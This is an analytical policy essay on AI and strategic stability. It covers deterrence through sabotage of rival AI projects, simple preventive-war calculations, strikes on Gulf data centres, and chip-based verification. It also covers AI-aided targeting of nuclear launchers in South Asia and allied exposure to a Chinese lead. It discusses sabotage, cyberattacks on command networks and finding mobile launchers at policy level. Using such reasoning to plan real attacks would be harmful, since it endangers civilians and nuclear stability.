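The proposal describes five steps of escalation. States begin by spying on a rival's developers, then move to covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, and physical attacks on data centres or their power supply. The last step is a wider conflict in which states threaten targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and his co-authors think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. They want rivals to make the steps clear in advance, so that nobody mistakes a limited act for the start of a war.

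The threat of sabotage can deter a state only if its rivals can see how far its project has advanced. Miles Brundage, writing in the RAND collection, doubts that outside signs alone could show whether a state is using its computing power for civilian or military ends. Hendrycks and his co-authors would rely on espionage at first, and they expect the threat of sabotage to push states into accepting inspections. They also suggest using AI inspectors to examine a rival's code on site and report only whether it broke the rules, though they admit this idea is speculative.

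Rivals must also be able to disrupt the project. *Superintelligence Strategy* treats this as the easy part because protection is so expensive. Burying a large data centre could make construction take three to five times as long and raise the project's cost to several hundred billion dollars, and hackers or disloyal staff could still do damage. Rendall and his co-authors doubt that cyberattacks would be enough, and they cite critiques including Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. A developer with spare copies of its model and a second data centre could start again. An American saboteur would also have many targets to find, because China has dozens of strong developers.

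Hendrycks and his co-authors partly answer this by presenting the standoff as temporary. Their argument does not need sabotage to work forever, because the standoff is meant to give states time to agree on verification.

The hardest condition to meet is recognising when a project becomes intolerable. CNAS warns that the phases before and after AGI may blur if AGI's arrival is neither sudden nor observable. Hendrycks and his co-authors call setting thresholds a "wicked" problem, one that needs constant adjustment and has no purely technical solution. The closest thing to a threshold in their paper is fully autonomous AI research. AI already does part of the research, so a rival would have to judge from outside when it had begun to do all of it.

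Finally, the threat has to be believable. Rendall and his co-authors find it hard to imagine one nuclear power going to war with another over activity that looks harmless. Covert sabotage is a more believable threat because the attacker risks less. But training an AI model has unpredictable results, so the victim might mistake an attack for an ordinary failure, and an attack can't deter anyone if nobody notices it. If the victim does notice, it may not know whom to blame, and it could wrongly suspect a third state whose networks the attackers had used.

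### When preventive action pays

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the rivals' expectations. Suppose a state that is falling behind values the contest at V. Its chance of prevailing is p if it acts now and q if it waits, and acting now brings an extra cost c, which includes any retaliation. Acting is then worth pV − c and waiting is worth qV. Preventive action pays when

(p − q)V > c.

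If p = 0.5, q = 0.1 and V = 100, the left side is 0.4 × 100 = 40. The state gains by acting if the extra cost is 20, but not if it is 60.

The weak point is q, because nobody knows what a rival's future AI will be able to do. Suppose there are two possibilities. Either the rival's lead becomes decisive and q falls to 0.1, or it changes nothing and q stays at 0.5. The result then depends on how likely the state thinks the first possibility is:

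| Believed chance that the lead becomes decisive | Gain before costs | Net gain if c = 20 | Net gain if c = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10 | −10 | −50 |
| 50% | 20 | 0 | −40 |
| 75% | 30 | +10 | −30 |
| 100% | 40 | +20 | −20 |

At a cost of 20, the state should act only if it thinks a decisive lead is more likely than not. Two governments with the same intelligence reports could easily disagree about whether it is. At a cost of 60, the state should not act even if it is certain of a decisive lead.

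A state that can learn more before it decides has a further reason to wait. In the 75% case, if attacking reduces the payoff by 20, attacking at once is worth 50 − 20 = 30. If the state can instead wait, find out which possibility is true, and still attack with the same reduction, its average payoff is 35. Three times out of four it attacks and gets 30, and otherwise it holds back and gets 50. Waiting is better than attacking at once, as long as the state can still attack later. Good information about a rival's AI can therefore prevent an attack, while very fast progress can make one more likely by removing the chance to attack later.

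In the RAND collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage disagrees, arguing that speed itself is dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety. The calculation supports Kreps's case for openness but not her case for speed.

Rendall and his co-authors' doubts about preventive war also fit the formula. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and so put the chance of a decisive lead close to zero. The chance that sabotage fails lowers p, and the risk of nuclear war raises c. If an attack carried a 5% chance of a nuclear war that the state valued at a loss of 1,000, that risk alone would add 50 to c. With p = 0.5, the gain cannot exceed 50.

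They still don't rule out sabotage. The United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and a government might take a similar risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. CNAS recommends that American officials rehearse deciding whether to intervene against a Chinese AGI project.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race between the United States and China as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by acting against the other, whatever the other does. If the two countries play only once, both choose sabotage, although both economies would grow most if they cooperated. Real governments deal with each other repeatedly, so they have more chances to reward restraint and punish sabotage.

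Past cases suggest that the target's strength greatly affects whether a rival attacks. Hendrycks and his co-authors cite Bertrand Russell, who they say proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and American plans against China's nuclear programme. Neither led to an attack. But Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007, and neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with. A middle power that suddenly pulled ahead of a hostile neighbour in AI could therefore be in more danger of a preventive strike than either superpower.

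Mueller stresses that leaders' expectations about AGI matter more for stability than the true pace of progress. Weisiger expects early gains to be limited, and argues that preventive attacks should be unlikely if policymakers come to share this view.

### Data centres as targets

Few third states could sabotage a leading AI project, but many host possible targets. Mueller's list of targets includes chip factories, data centres, power supplies and researchers. The supply chain for advanced chips runs through TSMC in Taiwan, Samsung in South Korea and ASML, a Dutch maker of chip-making machines. Rendall and his co-authors expect an AI race to make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to end in war.

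Data centres in third states have already been attacked. During the 2026 war with Iran, attacks disabled Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, which were still offline in September (Hindustan Times, *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, 2026). Amazon's cloud business, AWS, could not restore its Bahrain facility or one of its data zones in the Emirates, and customers had to move their work to other regions (Hindustan Times, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone*, 2026). Some customers lost data permanently (Markovic, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, 2026).

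Iran also claimed to have destroyed Amazon's central data hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, according to TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026). AWS's account supports the claim of lasting damage in Bahrain, but Markovic attributes the outage to drones.

Iran was at war with the United States, and these were American facilities close to its territory. There is no sign that Iran was trying to stop anyone from building superintelligence. Mueller had warned in 2025 that AI sites could become targets in wars fought for other reasons.

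The attacks support the claim in *Superintelligence Strategy* that data centres are hard to protect. They are weaker evidence for deterrence, since the prospect of retaliation did not stop Iran and the damage did not stop American AI development. They also show that rivals and enemies can hurt the leader without reaching its territory, since a state too weak to strike data centres in Virginia or Texas may still be able to strike those in Bahrain.

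Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend building large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos. This is practical in the American desert but hardly in Bahrain, which is about the size of a large city. They also want saboteurs to spare data centres that only run everyday services. But a host government may not know what a foreign company is running on its chips, in which case it could not reassure a suspicious rival.

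### Resilience and verifiable guarantees

MAIM depends on AI projects staying vulnerable to sabotage. Hendrycks and his co-authors compare fortified data centres to missile defences, which the United States and the Soviet Union limited by treaty in 1972 so that each would remain exposed to retaliation. They fear that even rumours of fortification could alarm a rival.

In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) want the United States to become less vulnerable by making its AI industry more resilient and preparing its forces to counter a rival's new AI-enabled weapons. They aim only to avoid disaster during the AI race, not to win or slow it.

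In the calculation above, a resilient target lowers p, because sabotage is less likely to work. A state that can counter its rival's new weapons has a higher q, because it has less to fear from waiting. If p fell from 0.5 to 0.4 and q rose from 0.1 to 0.25, the gain from attacking would drop from 40 to 15, and a loss of 20 would be enough to prevent the attack.

Rideout has the advantage of not requiring governments to agree on a threshold or see inside each other's laboratories. But the transition could be dangerous, because a rival that saw the United States fortifying its data centres might conclude that it had to strike before the work was finished. Rideout also does little to stop a state from building an AI that it can't control, which is one of the two dangers MAIM is supposed to prevent.

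Third states can use parts of this approach. A government can keep copies of essential data in a second country and make sure its ministries can switch suppliers. Such copies could have protected the Gulf customers whose data AWS could not recover, but storing data abroad also makes a government dependent on the country that holds it.

Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, would combine resilience with mutual restraint and assurance as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Assurance needs evidence, and some of it could come from the chips. Hardware-enabled guarantees are features that let a chip prove where it is or how someone is using it, or that restrict its use. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe several:

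- **Location checks.** A chip exchanges signals with known landmarks. If a reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip can't be more than 150 kilometres away, because no signal travels faster than light. Several landmarks together can show which country it is in.
- **Licences.** The chip needs a fresh cryptographic signature at regular intervals and stops working without one.
- **Limits on use.** The chip connects only to approved chips, so that nobody can secretly assemble a large cluster, or it runs existing models but does not train new ones.

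Brundage also proposes that inspectors compare the work a country declares with the most its known chips could have done, since a chip can do only so many calculations per second. If the declared work accounts for 90% of that capacity, at most 10% is left for a secret project. He calls the unexplained part "dark compute".

Hendrycks and his co-authors do not expect these methods to provide perfect security, and Brundage notes that a separate Chinese supply chain would complicate the accounting. Rendall and his co-authors warn that better algorithms may eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available hardware.

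Chip guarantees would be useful to third states but would make them dependent on whoever issues the licences. A country that hosts data centres could prove that they run only ordinary services, which would give an AI rival less reason to attack them. Such proof would not have helped the Emirates or Bahrain against Iran. The licence issuer could refuse to renew, which would shut down the host's hospitals along with any forbidden project. Brundage lists remote deactivation among the possible penalties for breaking an agreement. Third states would be safer from abuse if several governments had to agree before anyone could switch off a chip. Hendrycks and his co-authors mention joint off-switches, but they have the superpowers in mind.

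An agreement still looks distant. The historian Niall Ferguson saw little sign of one in June 2026 (Ferguson 2026, *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*). In the same RAND collection, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain that an agreement is difficult partly because civilian and military AI are so alike that checking one would expose secrets about the other. They propose that leading states and companies instead form a cartel, with common standards that make military systems easy to recognise. CNAS finds it hopeful that the American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May and told their officials to set up a channel for further talks. The channel is between the two powers, so the states that host their data centres and make their chips would have to press their own concerns separately.

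## India and Pakistan: could better AI make a small nuclear force vulnerable?

James Fearon's doubts about a disarming strike are less reassuring for states with small nuclear arsenals, such as India and Pakistan. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues that AI able to locate warheads and submarines would make preventive strikes more feasible and push states to keep their weapons ready for immediate launch. South Asia is a good place to examine this argument because India and Pakistan are neighbouring rivals with small arsenals, and they fought each other with missiles and drones in May 2025.

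### A chain of three arsenals

Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate the arsenals as of January 2026 for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI):

| | China | India | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warheads | 620 | 190 | 170 |
| Aircraft with a nuclear role | 20 | 48 | 36 |
| Land-based missile launchers | 775 | 88 | 126 |
| Submarine missile launchers | 72 | 16 | 0 |

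The United States has about 3,700 usable warheads and Russia about 4,400. China's land-based total includes 300 launchers for the DF-26, which can carry a nuclear or conventional warhead, but only about a third of them have a nuclear role. India's land-based missiles range from the Prithvi-II, which can fly 250 to 350 kilometres, to the Agni-V, which can fly more than 5,000 kilometres. Pakistan's range from the 70-kilometre Nasr to the 2,000-kilometre Shaheen-II. Pakistan has no nuclear weapons at sea yet, but a submarine-launched cruise missile may enter service around 2027.

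China, India and Pakistan have traditionally stored their warheads separately from the missiles and aircraft that would deliver them, and Pakistan still does. Kristensen and Korda think China may now have up to 34 warheads on operational missiles, and India may have about 12 on a submarine that occasionally patrols. They consider both figures quite uncertain.

South Asian Voices (2026), an online journal on the region's security, described in July how these arsenals form a "strategic chain". In this security dilemma, China expands its forces to deter the United States. India sees those forces as a threat and builds longer-range missiles and submarines, which alarm Pakistan.

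AI could add pressure to the chain of arms competition that runs from the United States through China and India to Pakistan. *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems* (Saalman, 2026) describes a 2018 report from Tsinghua University in Beijing, which said that AI-aided reconnaissance had increased Chinese and Russian fears that the United States would learn to track their mobile launchers. The report argued that AI could cause trouble without destroying deterrence, simply by weakening belief in retaliation. If China responded by building more missiles, and India then did the same, an American lead in AI could leave Pakistan less secure even though nobody in Washington had Pakistan in mind.

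Recent warhead counts fit the chain only loosely. During 2025 China added about 20 warheads and India about 10, while Pakistan's total stayed the same. Kristensen and Korda find that India's longer-range weapons appear to be meant for China, but they think the rivalry with Pakistan still heavily influences Indian planning.

### Finding launchers and submarines

To destroy a mobile launcher, an attacker has to spot it, recognise it and keep track of it until a weapon arrives. AI helps most with the first two steps, because software can compare far more images and radio signals than human analysts can. Keeping track depends more on how often a sensor passes overhead. If a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour and a missile arrives 15 minutes after the last sighting, the launcher could be anywhere within 10 kilometres of that point, an area of more than 300 square kilometres, although roads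 and terrain would narrow the search.

Recognising launchers is also harder than a high accuracy figure suggests, because lorries far outnumber them. Suppose an Indian system looked at all 126 Pakistani launchers and 100,000 lorries. If it caught 90% of the launchers and mistook 1% of the lorries for launchers, it would flag about 113 launchers and 1,000 lorries, so about nine in ten of its alarms would be false.

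Better AI would reduce those errors, but the defender can create new ones by building decoys, keeping launchers under cover and switching off their radios. The Tsinghua paper suggests attacking the enemy's sensors and using deception. It also mentions generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network learns to produce fakes good enough to fool another. A defender might use them to design decoys that an enemy's software would classify as real.

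Submarines are harder to find than lorries. Light and radar do not travel far through seawater, so navies mostly listen for sound. Noise from ships, waves and animals can drown out a quiet submarine. AI can pick out fainter patterns than a human listener can, but only in sounds that reach a sensor.

A simpler weakness of India's submarine force is its size. Only one boat goes on occasional patrol, and an attacker who sank it would destroy all 12 warheads at once. The boat's K-15 missiles have a range of only 700 kilometres, so it has to stay fairly close to its targets. The K-4, which Kristensen and Korda expect around 2027, has a range of 3,500 kilometres. Five times the range gives a submarine up to 25 times as much open sea to hide in while keeping the same target within reach.

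### Missile defence and command networks

Missile defence threatens a second strike by stopping the few missiles that survive the first attack. AI could track incoming missiles faster, help to tell warheads from decoys and choose which interceptor to fire at which target, but it cannot make the interceptors fly faster or supply more of them. The retaliating state can also add decoys or put several warheads on each missile. India and Pakistan are both working on missiles with several warheads. However, one missile with many warheads can destroy missiles in up to ten silos, which gives a state with silos a reason to fire its missiles before they are destroyed.

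An attack on command networks could prevent retaliation without destroying any missiles. An intruder might block the launch order or feed false information to the leader responsible for giving it. Rendall and colleagues add that a state could enter a confrontation without knowing that a hidden cyberattack had already compromised it. The attacker can't be sure the attack will work either, because fully testing its access would risk detection. It also needs a route into the network, and Weisiger's point about systems disconnected from the outside world applies to nuclear forces more than to almost anything else.

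The defender can prepare for the loss of its headquarters. India's government announced in 2003 that it had approved alternative chains of command for a retaliatory strike. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025), a paper on automated nuclear systems, says that AI could also improve early warning and make a state less likely to miss an attack. But early warning is less useful in South Asia than between the superpowers, because a ballistic missile takes only about seven minutes to cover the roughly 700 kilometres between Islamabad and New Delhi.

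Software does not guarantee good judgement either. The Soviet Union built a computer program called VRYAN to assess the risk of an American first strike, but still raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in 1983 in response to Able Archer, a NATO exercise.

### How many launchers would survive?

Suppose an attacker has a probability p = 0.9 of finding and destroying each launcher, independently of the others. The chance that it destroys all n launchers is pⁿ, and the average number of survivors is n(1 − p).

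| Launchers | Average survivors | Chance of losing all of them | p needed for an even chance of destroying all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2 | 12% | 96.6% |
| 126 (Pakistan's land-based launchers) | about 13 | 1 in 580,000 | 99.5% |
| 200 | 20 | below 1 in a billion | 99.7% |

An attacker with a 90% chance of destroying each launcher would therefore still expect Pakistan to have about 13 land-based launchers left. Missile defence would help the attacker much more against a small force than against a large one. If the attacker also intercepted half of the surviving missiles, assuming one missile per launcher, the chance that no missile got through would rise from 12% to 36% for a force of 20 launchers. For 200 launchers, it would still be only about 1 in 29,000.

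These figures are reassuring only if the launchers fail independently. Let s be the chance that the attacker has found one weakness that exposes the whole force, such as a way into the command network or a radio signal that every launcher gives off. The chance of losing everything is then

s + (1 − s)pⁿ.

If s is 5%, this comes to about 17% for 20 launchers and 5% for 200. More launchers would not bring it below 5%, because they would have the same weakness. AI matters here because it is good at tasks like searching years of data for a pattern common to all of an enemy's launchers.

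Storage is another shared weakness, because in a surprise attack on Pakistan, the number of places that hold warheads would matter more than the number of launchers. If Pakistan kept its warheads at ten sites, an attacker with a 90% chance of destroying each site would have a 35% chance of destroying them all. Moving the warheads to 126 launchers would cut that risk to 1 in 580,000, on the same assumptions. A government that fears an attack therefore has a strong reason to disperse its warheads before a crisis becomes a war.

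Sending out mobile missiles and submarines to keep them safe could deter an enemy, but the enemy could also read it as preparation for an attack. *Modeling the Performance of the Burevestnik Nuclear-Powered Cruise Missile* (2026) makes this point about a Russian missile that Moscow could launch early to protect it. Better surveillance makes the misreading more likely in one respect, because it reveals movements that would once have gone unnoticed. Rendall and colleagues point out that even unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis.

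Leaders who fear for their command network may delegate the authority to launch, because dispersed weapons are useless if the order to fire never arrives. In a classification used by South Asian Voices, the scholars Giles David Arceneaux and Peter Feaver call Pakistan's system conditional, meaning that control is central in peacetime but passes down quickly in a crisis. Technical teams at a Pakistani nuclear base can bypass the coded locks on the weapons in a crisis. Arceneaux and Feaver call India's and China's systems assertive, meaning that political leaders keep tight control throughout. That control may be loosening, since the crew of a submarine carrying warheads needs some prior authority, or at least the physical ability, to fire if an attack kills the leadership.

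Having many independent launchers makes it unlikely that all of them will be destroyed, but if commanders are delegated the power to fire them, it also makes a mistaken launch more likely. Suppose that in a crisis each of 100 commanders has a one in 10,000 chance per day of launching without a valid order. Over ten days, the chance that at least one of them does so is almost 10%.

A government could instead automate retaliation, as the Soviet Union did with its Dead Hand system. Rendall and colleagues think this might appeal to weaker states that are falling further behind. There is no public sign that India or Pakistan has automated retaliation. Kristensen and Korda assume that AI in all nuclear-armed states mainly supports tasks such as maintenance, training and routine monitoring.

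### The conflict of May 2025

On 22 April 2025 attackers killed 26 tourists in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. On 7 May India struck nine sites across the border, and four days of fighting followed. Stimson Center's *Four Days in May* (2025) separates the evidence from an unusual amount of false information on both sides. For the first time, India used cruise missiles against Pakistan, and Pakistan fired conventionally armed short-range ballistic missiles at India. Both sides also attacked with drones. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian jets on the first day, but the evidence supports up to four.

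Both governments tried to limit the escalation, and they made fewer open nuclear threats than in many earlier crises. But India struck air and missile bases that Kristensen and Korda judge to have nuclear missions. Pakistan's prime minister then called a meeting of the body that oversees the country's nuclear weapons.

Another incident involved the Kirana Hills, an area associated with Pakistan's nuclear infrastructure. The Wire reports that General Anil Chauhan, India's former chief of defence staff, said in August 2026 that India had not targeted the hills. He said India had sent loitering munitions, drones that circle until they find something to attack, to look for radars around a nearby airbase. One that found no radar "must have come and hit one of those hills," he said. If he is right, a weapon searching for a conventional target hit one of the most sensitive places in Pakistan without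 anyone having decided to strike there.

The Indian Army's own account is the main evidence about AI. In October 2025 Lieutenant General Rajiv Sahni, who had run its information systems during the conflict, said that AI had located Pakistani equipment with 94% accuracy. The Tribune's *AI enables 94 per cent accuracy in targeting enemy assets* reports that the army had recorded Pakistani radio emissions for 26 years, along with where each piece of equipment had moved and which unit used it. The software combined this history with live feeds from drones, radars and satellites to predict where a gun or missile unit would be along the border. According to ThePrint's *Op Sindoor is India’s first AI-enabled operation*, the army brought together 23 applications and kept a "human in the loop", meaning that people remained part of the decision to strike.

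The 94% figure concerns units near the border, many of them presumably using their radios in a war. A nuclear launcher hidden far inland would behave differently, so the figure doesn't show how well a disarming strike would work. Sahni also doesn't say whether it counts equipment that the software missed, or places it flagged where there was nothing. Even if India could destroy 94% of Pakistan's land-based launchers, about eight would survive on average. The 26 years of data are more worrying for Pakistan, because they could reveal habits that many units share, and the launchers' chances of survival would then no longer be independent of one another.

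Pakistan's surveillance had mixed results. Chauhan said that when India moved a couple of BrahMos cruise missile units or similar weapons, the Pakistanis found out, though he could not tell whether they had learned it from satellites or spies. But Pakistani briefings put an Indian aircraft carrier group 100 to 200 nautical miles from its true position. Submarines are harder to find than carriers, so Pakistan could not have located one.

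### What China did for Pakistan

The evidence is strongest for technical support. In May 2026 Chinese state television interviewed an engineer who had supported Pakistan's Chinese-made J-10CE fighters in Pakistan during the conflict. *China confirms it helped Pakistan's air force during war with India* (Choi and Zhang) describes this as the first Chinese confirmation of on-site help. According to Asia Society's *PLA Watch #21* (2026), Chinese arms exports more generally now come with technical and operational support as well as equipment. Chauhan thought the engineers' presence was unremarkable because India's foreign suppliers provide similar support to India.

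Indian claims about Chinese intelligence support go further. Days after the fighting, The Japan Times (2025) reported that the head of a research group under India's defence ministry said China had helped Pakistan reorganise its radar and adjust its satellite coverage of India. Narang (2025), in an openly partisan monograph from the same group, alleges that Chinese surveillance from space also helped in planning the April attack. In July the deputy chief of India's army said that Pakistan had received "live inputs" from China about Indian positions. Arab News' *China helped Pakistan with ‘live inputs’ in conflict with India* (2025) notes that he did not explain how India knew, and India had earlier reported no sign of actual Chinese help.

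Pakistan's army chief called India's claim of Chinese military support "irresponsible and incorrect", and China described its military cooperation with Pakistan as normal (Dawn's *Army chief, Beijing rebuff India’s claim of military support* (2025)). A year later Chauhan said that India could not establish whether China had passed on targeting data, and that asserting it would be "speculation". He added that anyone can buy satellite images. His caution is more credible because the accusation came from his own side, although India and China were trying to repair relations when he spoke.

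There is even less evidence that Chinese AI was involved. A January 2026 article in South Asian Voices examines the Pakistani air force's AI centre, which some Indians suspected of links to China's forces. It finds research exchanges but no sign of shared operational systems or live data links. The Indian analyst Pravin Sawhney nonetheless credits Pakistan's performance to Chinese-made information systems and the BeiDou navigation satellites, in China-Global South Project's *Chinese Information Warfare Tech Gave Pakistan the Advantage* (2025). India's Press Information Bureau, by contrast, claims that the Indian air force bypassed and jammed Pakistan's Chinese-supplied air defences in 23 minutes. Each account describes part of the fighting, since Pakistan did well in the air on the first day and Indian missiles later hit targets across much of the country.

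Indian planners now have to allow for Chinese help to Pakistan in the next conflict, whether or not China helped in 2025. The Caravan's *The Dragon in the Room* argues that Pakistan is no longer a standalone threat. A state without frontier AI could use a list of target coordinates that a patron had produced with it. India would then have to protect its launchers from Chinese satellites and software even in a war with Pakistan alone.

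### Do AI plans make the region less stable?

India has announced more AI projects than Pakistan. It plans to launch 52 AI-based satellites over five years, and its army is building a shared AI platform for operations, intelligence, logistics and training. At his October briefing, Sahni also promised a military language model within about six months. Official documents contain very little about nuclear uses of AI. Saalman found that the word "nuclear" does not appear in a long 2022 report on military AI by India's Department of Defence Production.

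Pakistan's air force founded its AI centre, CENTAIC, in 2020 to work on electronic warfare, recognising threats and combining data. Pakistan has announced plans to buy 40 Chinese J-35 stealth fighters, and its government says China has offered it early-warning aircraft. At the United Nations, Pakistan calls for meaningful human control over military AI. India told a UN meeting on autonomous weapons in 2025 that human judgement and oversight are essential, but it has not endorsed the declarations of the main international summits on military AI. The two countries use similar language, but SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* notes that states have no agreed definition of human control over nuclear decisions.

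The January article in South Asian Voices argues that these programmes are destabilising. In a crisis, a government is supposed to detect an event, find out who was responsible, deliberate and then respond, but AI compresses these stages. The same satellites now support both battlefield operations and nuclear deterrence, so jamming one to protect a tank column could look like the start of a nuclear attack. In the article's worst case, a single false alarm triggers retaliation within seconds.

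That scenario requires a government to let a machine order the retaliation, but India's doctrine reserves nuclear use for a political council chaired by the prime minister. In a slower and more plausible version, a prime minister with seven minutes to decide may not feel free to ignore a warning that an AI system reports with high confidence.

Other experts in the region see benefits. Sareen, in *Algorithmic Sovereignty in South Asia*, treats India's home-grown AI as a source of battlefield advantage and military independence. These benefits don't resolve the worry about stability, but they help explain why India is unlikely to stop developing military AI. The Tsinghua authors, who fear for the safety of launchers, also argue that better reconnaissance could calm distrustful rivals by giving leaders more credible information. A scholar at Dalian Maritime University made a similar case in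 2022 for more reliable early warning. Retired Indian officers tend to accept military AI but want human oversight and more openness about it. One of them, Prakash Menon, proposed in 2023 that India declare it will never let AI launch nuclear weapons on its own.

The two sides are partly talking about different information. A government is safer and calmer when it knows that a neighbour is not preparing to attack, but the neighbour becomes afraid when that government knows where the neighbour's launchers are. One satellite can provide both kinds of information, and the neighbour cannot check which use the satellite's owner intends.

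This makes direct communication more valuable. The January article proposes a secure line between the two armies' operations chiefs, open at all hours and connected to the air forces' control rooms. The July article proposes that states announce missile tests in advance, especially tests at sea. Chauhan wants both sides to keep nuclear sites off their lists of conventional targets. That would be hard with mobile missiles, because India and Pakistan both have types that can carry either nuclear or conventional warheads, and a picture of the launcher may not show which it is carrying.

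## Japan, South Korea and Taiwan if China took the lead

China has neither the best AI models nor most of the chips, so a Chinese lead is hypothetical. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan still have reason to plan for one, because all three are within range of Chinese missiles and count on American help in a war.

### Better models or faster adoption

China could overtake the United States in militarily useful AI by building better models, or by putting slightly worse models into more weapons and headquarters and doing so sooner. The evidence from 2026 makes the second route more plausible.

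Chinese developers had a good year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, published in September, describes how Moonshot's Kimi K3 model rattled Washington and Wall Street in July. But catching up is easier than overtaking, because a follower can copy the leader's work. To get ahead, China would have to train better models than the American laboratories with a fraction of their chips.

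China's military could use more advanced models than the American military, even if Chinese laboratories were behind, by adopting new models faster. Armed forces have to test a new model, connect it to their own data and train people before they can use it. Suppose this takes the American military 24 months and the Chinese military 12. American units would then be using models from 24 months ago. Chinese units would be using models that match the best American ones of 19 months ago (12 months for adoption plus the average seven-month lag between Chinese and American models), which would put them five months ahead. These adoption delays are invented, and there is little public evidence about the real ones.

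China is also better placed to build the machines that AI would control. Its factories produce about 30% of the world's manufacturing output, around double the American share, according to Matthews (2025) in the Chatham House comment *The world should take the prospect of Chinese tech dominance seriously*. China also now spends more each year on military equipment than the United States does, according to a Washington defence consultancy cited in CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. That spending covers much more than AI, but it matters here because a military needs enough missiles to make use of targeting software.

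Sung-han Kim, South Korea's national security adviser in 2022–23, argues in *AI Moment for the U.S.-ROK Alliance* that Beijing cares less about reaching artificial general intelligence first than about spreading existing AI through factories, cities and unmanned weapons. In the commentary, published by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, he makes a good case that China has the industry to do this, but he gives no figures for how much AI its armed forces use.

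### What the Chinese military is trying to buy

The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, publishes some of its needs as open requests to companies. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024. Many were for software to find ships and submarines. Some units wanted to track ships by combining data from several kinds of sensor, and others wanted to pick out submarines in sonar recordings or help torpedoes home in on a target. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles. The PLA also wants software that advises commanders, partly because it sees weaknesses in its officer corps.

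The PLA also uses commercial language models. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a request from August 2025 for a DeepSeek-based system to translate documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another unit wanted DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles. A third, in Anhui province, wanted a practice network for cyber operations that could work with DeepSeek and carry out "intelligent attack".

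Some of the PLA's work on AI depends on American technology. In May 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100s, which companies can't sell to China without an American licence. The documents don't show how many such chips the PLA has obtained, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that the PLA can't rely on American chips. Chinese researchers have also reportedly used OpenAI and Anthropic models to train defence systems (Baptista, 2026, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems*). The American measures of November 2026 against smuggled chips and distillation could therefore slow the PLA as well as Chinese companies.

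A request shows what a unit wants, which may differ greatly from what it has. Most of the 9,000 requests had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, and Probasco and colleagues found none for a major weapons system. This looks like widespread experimentation. The collection leaves out classified projects, and the requests are no longer online, so other researchers can't easily check them.

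Contract awards are better evidence than requests, and CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, from the same Georgetown University centre, counts 2,857 AI-related awards over the same two years. Of the 1,560 organisations that won them, only 338 won more than one. State-owned companies and research institutes with long-standing military ties still lead, so China's many commercial AI developers do not yet dominate military work.

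Jones, Heginbotham and Byman (2026), in *Peace Disease*, looked for the PLA's weaknesses because most studies focus on its strengths. They interviewed American, Japanese, Taiwanese and other military personnel who had dealt directly with Chinese forces. They call submarine and anti-submarine warfare the Chinese navy's "Achilles' heel". They also expect the PLA to have trouble hitting targets it had not planned for, coordinating its services, and making quick decisions under a system that pairs each commander with a political commissar.

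The PLA's requests aim at several of these weaknesses. Software might well help with sonar or unplanned targets, but it is less likely to help with corruption. Jones and colleagues warn that some units may have fabricated their maintenance and logistics records. If the PLA trained software on fabricated records to predict which spare parts its ships needed, the predictions would be wrong.

### When the protector falls behind

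Suppose the United States comes to an ally's defence with probability c. The defence succeeds with probability w if American forces come and a if the ally fights alone. The overall chance of a successful defence is then

cw + (1 − c)a.

If the United States had an 80% chance of intervening to defend one of these states, and the defense had a 70% chance of succeeding with American help and a 20% chance without it, the overall chance of success would be 60%. A Chinese lead in AI could lower the chance of success with American help, because better sensors and larger drone fleets would put American ships at greater risk. If that chance fell to 50%, the overall chance would drop to 44%. An American president who expected heavier losses might also hesitate to intervene, and if the chance of intervention then fell to 60%, the overall chance would be 38%.

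The formula also shows why an ally might arm in response, since its own weapons are worth more to it when its protector is less reliable. Raising a from 0.2 to 0.4 adds 0.04 to the overall chance when c is 0.8, but 0.08 when c is 0.6. The formula leaves out nuclear weapons, which might deter China even if it expected to win a conventional war. But the ally then has to believe that Washington would risk American cities, which de Gaulle doubted in 1959.

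If American and allied forces had difficulty operating together, w would fall further. *Integrated Technologies, Fragmented Governance* (Ariga, 2026) reports that the United States, Japan and South Korea have shared warnings of North Korean missile launches in real time since December 2023. If American forces automated quickly to catch up with China, an allied headquarters that still checked every step by hand would slow them down, and the Americans might start to act without it.

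Closer links also create risk, because every satellite, cable and shared database is another place to attack. Ariga points out that an intruder who can make commanders doubt a warning system's data doesn't have to destroy the system.
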